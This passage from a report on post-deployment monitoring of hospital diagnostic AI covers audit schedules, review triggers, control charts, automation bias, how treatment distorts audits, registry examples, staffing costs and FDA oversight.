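| Low: little effect on health | Sorting of non-urgent scans | Monthly | User feedback and a short yearly review |

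Research on how fast models deteriorate gives some support for yearly audits. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test of models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million discharge records in Maryland. The models could remain effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Another study followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. They still ranked patients well by risk, but their calibration drifted, which an audit that looked only at the AUC would have missed. All these models used patient records, so models that read images may deteriorate at a different pace.

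Frequent audits don't help much if each one covers too few cases. A hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year would have 15 in a quarterly audit, so a measured sensitivity of 62% would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The positive predictive value of COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis score, is calculated biweekly. If that means every two weeks, each figure covers about 110 alerts, and if the true value were 20%, the measured value could easily be anywhere from 13% to 28%. In a small hospital, the most useful part of a quarterly audit is probably reading the individual cases the tool missed.

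### Triggers for an extra review

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals define safety thresholds before launch and start a review when a tool crosses one. Other events should also trigger a review, even if every measure still looks normal.

| Trigger | Example | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| A measure crosses its limit | Positive predictive value falls below the agreed minimum | Check the data, then read a sample of false flags |
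| A change in software or equipment | The vendor installs a new version, or radiology buys a new scanner | Run the tool on stored cases with known diagnoses |
| A change in patients | The hospital opens a cancer unit, or an epidemic begins | Compare flag volume and disease rates with earlier months |
| A safety report | A clinician finds a bleed that the software missed | Look for the same error in similar scans |
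| A shift in override rates | Radiologists reject 4% of flags instead of 10% | Have clinicians read a sample without the AI |

An unexplained gap between demographic groups is another trigger, with the limits discussed earlier.

Hospitals will receive more useful reports if reporting is easy. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look odd. They also want hospitals to record near misses, which are often more common than harmful events and can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone.

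A hospital could set one limit for reviewing a tool and another for pausing it, for example a review if sensitivity falls by five points and a pause if it falls by 15. The radiology practice parameter advises considering stop rules that apply if a tool's performance in children deteriorates significantly, if children's scans are repeatedly routed to the wrong software, or if override rates in children stay high. Children are a sensible priority because many tools are meant only for adults.

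### What a hospital can measure, from fastest to slowest

The fastest measurements say the least about whether patients are getting the right diagnosis.

| Measurement | Typical delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Minutes to a day | Broken data feeds, changed units, new scanner settings | A change in what the inputs mean for diagnosis |
| Flag volume | A day to a week | A sudden change in the model or the patients | Lost accuracy that leaves the number of flags unchanged |
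| Clinician agreement | Days to weeks | Outputs that clinicians find implausible | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Errors against the reference diagnosis | Days for a bleed, two years or more for a cancer missed at screening | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value | Disease that nobody ever diagnoses |
| Patient outcomes | Months to years | Whether the tool helps patients | Small effects, or effects with several possible causes |

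Stable inputs and a stable number of flags are only weak reassurance. A tool can keep raising 100 flags a month while the number of correct ones falls from 30 to 15. Inputs can also stay the same while their meaning changes, which is called concept drift. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines under which patients with the same test results receive a different diagnosis. A hospital can detect concept drift only by comparing the tool's outputs with diagnoses.

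However, many changes in the inputs are harmless. If a hospital starts treating younger patients, its data will change, but the model may work just as well. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing in stages. The team first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, and then looks for the patients most affected.

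This order saves effort because confirmed diagnoses are often slow and expensive to obtain. But some kinds of concept drift occur without a change in the inputs, so a hospital still needs scheduled audits of accuracy.

### What agreement rates hide

The radiology practice parameter recommends recording in a standard form whether clinicians accept, reject or override each output. These records are cheap and quick to analyse, but a high agreement rate may mean that the AI is good or only that its reviewers defer to it.

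| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI gets wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Errors the radiologists overrule | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Errors that reach patients | 2 | 32 |

Hospital A has a better AI than hospital B, and its radiologists catch 80% of the AI's errors, compared with 20% at hospital B. Radiologists agree with the AI at the same rate in both hospitals, even though 16 times as many errors reach patients at hospital B.

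A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Overrides may fall after a software update because the new version is better or because radiologists have stopped checking. A rise may mean that the AI is getting worse, or that staff are dismissing alerts because they are tired of them.

#### A sample read without the AI

A hospital can tell these explanations apart by having clinicians read a random sample of recent cases without seeing the AI's output or the original report. In a sample of 300 scans, the AI would have made about three errors at hospital A and 12 at hospital B. The team can then check how many of those errors the original radiologist accepted. The second reader can be wrong too, so a third clinician or the patient's later tests should settle disagreements.

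The sample must include cases that the AI did not flag, since clinicians' deference to the AI seems to be most harmful in those cases. If the disease is rare, a random sample will include very few cases of it, so the hospital could add cases with scores just below the threshold, as long as it reports them separately.

#### A fixed local test set

A fixed test set is a collection of the hospital's own past cases with well-established diagnoses. The data science lead runs every new version of the software on it, ideally before clinicians start using that version. The cases don't change, so any difference in the results must come from the software.

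Testing both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 bleeds and the new one finds 170. If the versions were tested on different patients, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .13). But if they were tested on the same patients, and the new version missed 12 bleeds that the old one found and found only two that the old one missed, chance is an unlikely explanation (P = .01).

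A test set can't show whether clinicians defer to the software. It also becomes less representative as patients and scanners change, so the hospital should add recent cases every year and keep the older ones for comparison. The hospital should not give the cases to the vendor, which might train the next version on them.

### Telling a real change from chance

Every measure varies from month to month, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to investigate. The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots a measure over time between two limits. The team investigates when the measure crosses either one. The limits are usually set three standard errors above and below the expected value, and a stable process crosses them by chance in about one check in 370.

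If software normally flags 10% of a department's 1,000 monthly head scans, the limits would be about 7.2% and 12.8%, so a drop to 7% would raise an alarm. In a department with 200 scans a month, the limits would be 3.6% and 16.4%, and the same drop would look like ordinary variation.

Ordinary control charts are slow to detect small changes. If the larger department's flag rate fell to 9% and stayed there, the chart would take nearly four years on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with common settings would take about ten months. It is better suited to gradual drift because it adds up the deviations from the expected value, after subtracting a small allowance for chance, until a lasting change pushes the total over the limit.

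#### Repeated tests and false alarms

Frequent testing produces false alarms even when nothing is wrong. If a hospital tests a tool's performance in eight demographic groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, it runs 96 tests a year and should expect about five false alarms (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). If the tests are independent, the chance of a year without any is less than 1%.

A similar problem arises when a hospital keeps retesting a growing set of data. If each test uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 19% by the tenth test. Sequential tests use stricter limits each time to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at a chosen level.

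The simplest correction for many tests is to divide the 5% by 96 and require a P value below about .0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year under 5% but makes real problems harder to detect. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity would take about 690 cases in each group, compared with 290 at the 5% level. Dolin and colleagues point to less strict methods, which limit the proportion of alarms that are false rather than the chance of having any.

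A hospital could also wait for a second month to confirm an alarm. If each month's data were independent, this would cut the expected number of false alarms from about five a year to one every four years, but it would add a month's delay. It doesn't work if the hospital measures sensitivity over a rolling 12 months, because consecutive results share 11 months of data and the second alarm would mostly repeat the first.

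The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the tool. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a view of monitoring in which the aim is to minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model, so speed matters more than a precise estimate. For a sepsis score, a few unnecessary investigations a year are probably better than a long delay in finding a real fault. A low-risk tool can have stricter criteria for raising an alarm.

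### How treatment distorts an audit

Successful treatment can make an accurate risk score look inaccurate. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another ten who will deteriorate. The table shows how the audit results would change as treatment of the flagged patients improves.

| | No treatment | Treatment saves 20 | Treatment saves 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
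| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The model makes the same predictions in every column, but its results look worse as care improves. A hospital with a minimum positive predictive value of 15% would investigate the model just when staff were using it most successfully. Retraining the model on these data could cause harm, because it might learn to rate patients as low risk when they resemble those whom treatment saved.

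#### Monitoring untreated patients

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes looking only at patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it can't have changed their outcomes. These patients tend to have low scores, so their overall accuracy figures would be misleading, and the paper tracks calibration instead (how often patients with a given score deteriorate).

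Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted 30% risk of deteriorating, and clinicians treat 60 of them. If the prediction is still right, about 12 of the 40 untreated patients should deteriorate. A CUSUM chart can show whether the rate among untreated patients moves away from 30% over time.

The method needs one of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients who have the same score, and who match on the other recorded characteristics that affect treatment, would have had the same risk without treatment. This often won't be true, because clinicians can see signs of illness that the record doesn't capture. If they treat the sickest patients, perhaps only eight of the 40 untreated patients (20%) will deteriorate, even though the model is accurate.

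The second assumption allows for this bias as long as it stays constant. The hospital would take 20% as its baseline, and a rise to 30% would still indicate that something had changed. But the bias could shift if clinicians came to trust the model more and relied less on how patients looked. The chart might then raise an alarm even though the model had not changed.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on past records with a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a version of the calculator that was not updated, while a version they continually retrained remained well calibrated. They caution that the data used to update a model should be separate from the data used to monitor it.

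The method is likely to work worst for the tools that clinicians trust most. If clinicians treat almost everyone with a high score, very few untreated patients remain to show whether high scores are still accurate. The researchers warn that too much trust in a model can delay detecting a fault.

#### Randomising treatment and reviewing charts

The 2023 paper also considers choosing at random which patients receive the treatment, so that treated and untreated patients are comparable. In its example, a model predicts unplanned returns to hospital, and the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. Randomising appointments may be acceptable if nobody knows whether they help, but withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis would not be.

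The paper compares three standards that a hospital could monitor. The model's average predictive value is the easiest to interpret. A stricter standard sets a minimum for each subgroup, and the strictest requires that predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient. Stricter standards can detect problems sooner, but their alarms are harder to interpret because they may concern only a few patients or reflect a weakness the model had from the start.

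For sepsis, reading charts is probably the most practical solution. Physicians can judge whether a flagged patient had signs of a serious infection when the alert appeared, whatever happened later. In the San Diego review described earlier, reading the charts showed that many apparent false alarms involved a suspected infection.

Treatment distorts audits of image-reading AI less, because a bleed remains visible on the original scan even if the patient recovers. But these audits are prone to a related problem called verification bias. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whom the AI flags, many of the cancers it misses will not appear in the records, and its sensitivity will look too high. Rereading a sample of unflagged scans also helps reduce this bias.

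### Monitoring in real hospitals

A radiology pilot at Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England shows that a hospital can monitor several vendors' products together. *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, published by Newton's Tree, reports that the company's dashboard displayed measurements within 20 seconds of each AI output. Radiologists helped design the dashboard and compared their own readings with the AI's at regular intervals. The pilot revealed recurring image artefacts, which staff could try to fix at their source.

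It also found more automation bias at one site than elsewhere, and the company says this finding can guide training and changes in workflow. This is a promising use of monitoring, but the account gives no figures and doesn't explain how the team measured automation bias. If the team mainly measured agreement with the AI, the site may have had easier scans. The company's chief executive wrote the account, which doesn't report whether deference fell afterwards.

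The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets hospitals compare their results with those of others. A language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report, with the patient's identity removed, and the registry compares them with the AI's output (American College of Radiology, 2026). Staff at each hospital can then investigate disagreements. The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the brain, collapsed lung and blood clots in the lung. It also records the equipment, scanning protocols and software version (American College of Radiology, *Assess-AI FAQs*), which could help a hospital trace a sudden change to its cause.

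The registry's main weakness is that it uses the radiologist's report as the reference. If the radiologist saw the AI's output and deferred to it when it was wrong, the registry counts the error as agreement, so hospitals A and B in the earlier example would look the same. Comparison with national figures doesn't solve this if deference is common everywhere. Radiologists at participating hospitals should therefore still read a sample of scans without the AI.

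Few hospitals seem to have used the registry. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining, though the number connected has probably grown since.

Few documented cases exist of a hospital noticing that a diagnostic model was failing and pausing it. The best known dates from April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts. Finlayson and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021) attributed the decision to spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. A hospital can easily notice a sudden rise in alerts without checking them against confirmed diagnoses. It is much harder to notice that a model has begun to miss more disease, and the evidence lacks examples of hospitals doing so.

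### Staff and costs

Most of the cost of a full audit is staff time. If a clinician needs five minutes to reread a scan, a sample of 300 takes 25 hours. Reviewing 100 patients' charts at 15 minutes each takes another 25 hours, or 50 if two physicians read every chart. Suppose a full audit takes 60 hours. A hospital with 20 tools would need 4,800 hours a year to audit them all every quarter, which is the work of two or three full-time staff. Yearly audits would take 1,200 hours. These are rough assumptions, but they show why few hospitals could audit every tool on the high-risk schedule.

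False alarms add to the workload. If each tool produced the expected five false alarms a year and each alarm took two days to investigate, 20 tools would generate about 200 days of unnecessary work, or most of one person's working year. A hospital that can't spare the staff time should monitor fewer measures and choose them carefully.

Automated checks take few resources to run once they work, but someone has to connect them to the hospital's systems. Newton's Tree says that expanding the Leeds system will require investment in integration and training. The radiology practice parameter allows one person to fill several roles and allows help from vendors or regional groups. Even so, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and concluded that continuous surveillance is underused and that hospitals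 differ in their capacity to govern AI.

### What the FDA expects after clearance

The FDA's requirements after clearance apply mainly to manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers must report adverse events and follow quality management rules, as they do for other devices. US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Like ordinary incident reporting, these duties are a poor way to detect drift.

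The FDA's most direct advice on drift is still a draft. In January 2025 the agency wrote that manufacturers generally "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reported. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising this guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. Even final guidance is not legally binding. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA.

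The rules on updates are more settled. A manufacturer that changes a device significantly must generally make a new submission to the FDA. Under a 2022 law, it can avoid this for some changes by describing in advance what they are and how it will test them, in a "predetermined change control plan". A plan might cover retraining on images from a new scanner. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to tell users about the changes and carry them out exactly as planned.

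A hospital may therefore receive a new version that the FDA has not examined individually and that nobody has tested on the hospital's own scanners and patients. The radiology practice parameter advises manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version and to report changes in performance for particular groups. It also advises hospitals to record whether each tool has a change control plan and what the plan covers. A hospital's contract could require this notice and give the hospital the right to test the new version before using it.

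The FDA may ask for more monitoring. In September 2025 it sought advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress later told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this work. On 3 December 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In the meantime, ECRI advises hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who may switch the device off.

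The rules for language models are the least settled. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after release. Some diagnostic language models may fall outside the rules that the FDA enforces, so a hospital that uses one could be the only organisation checking its accuracy. The radiology practice parameter recommends extra local oversight for tools that the FDA does not regulate.
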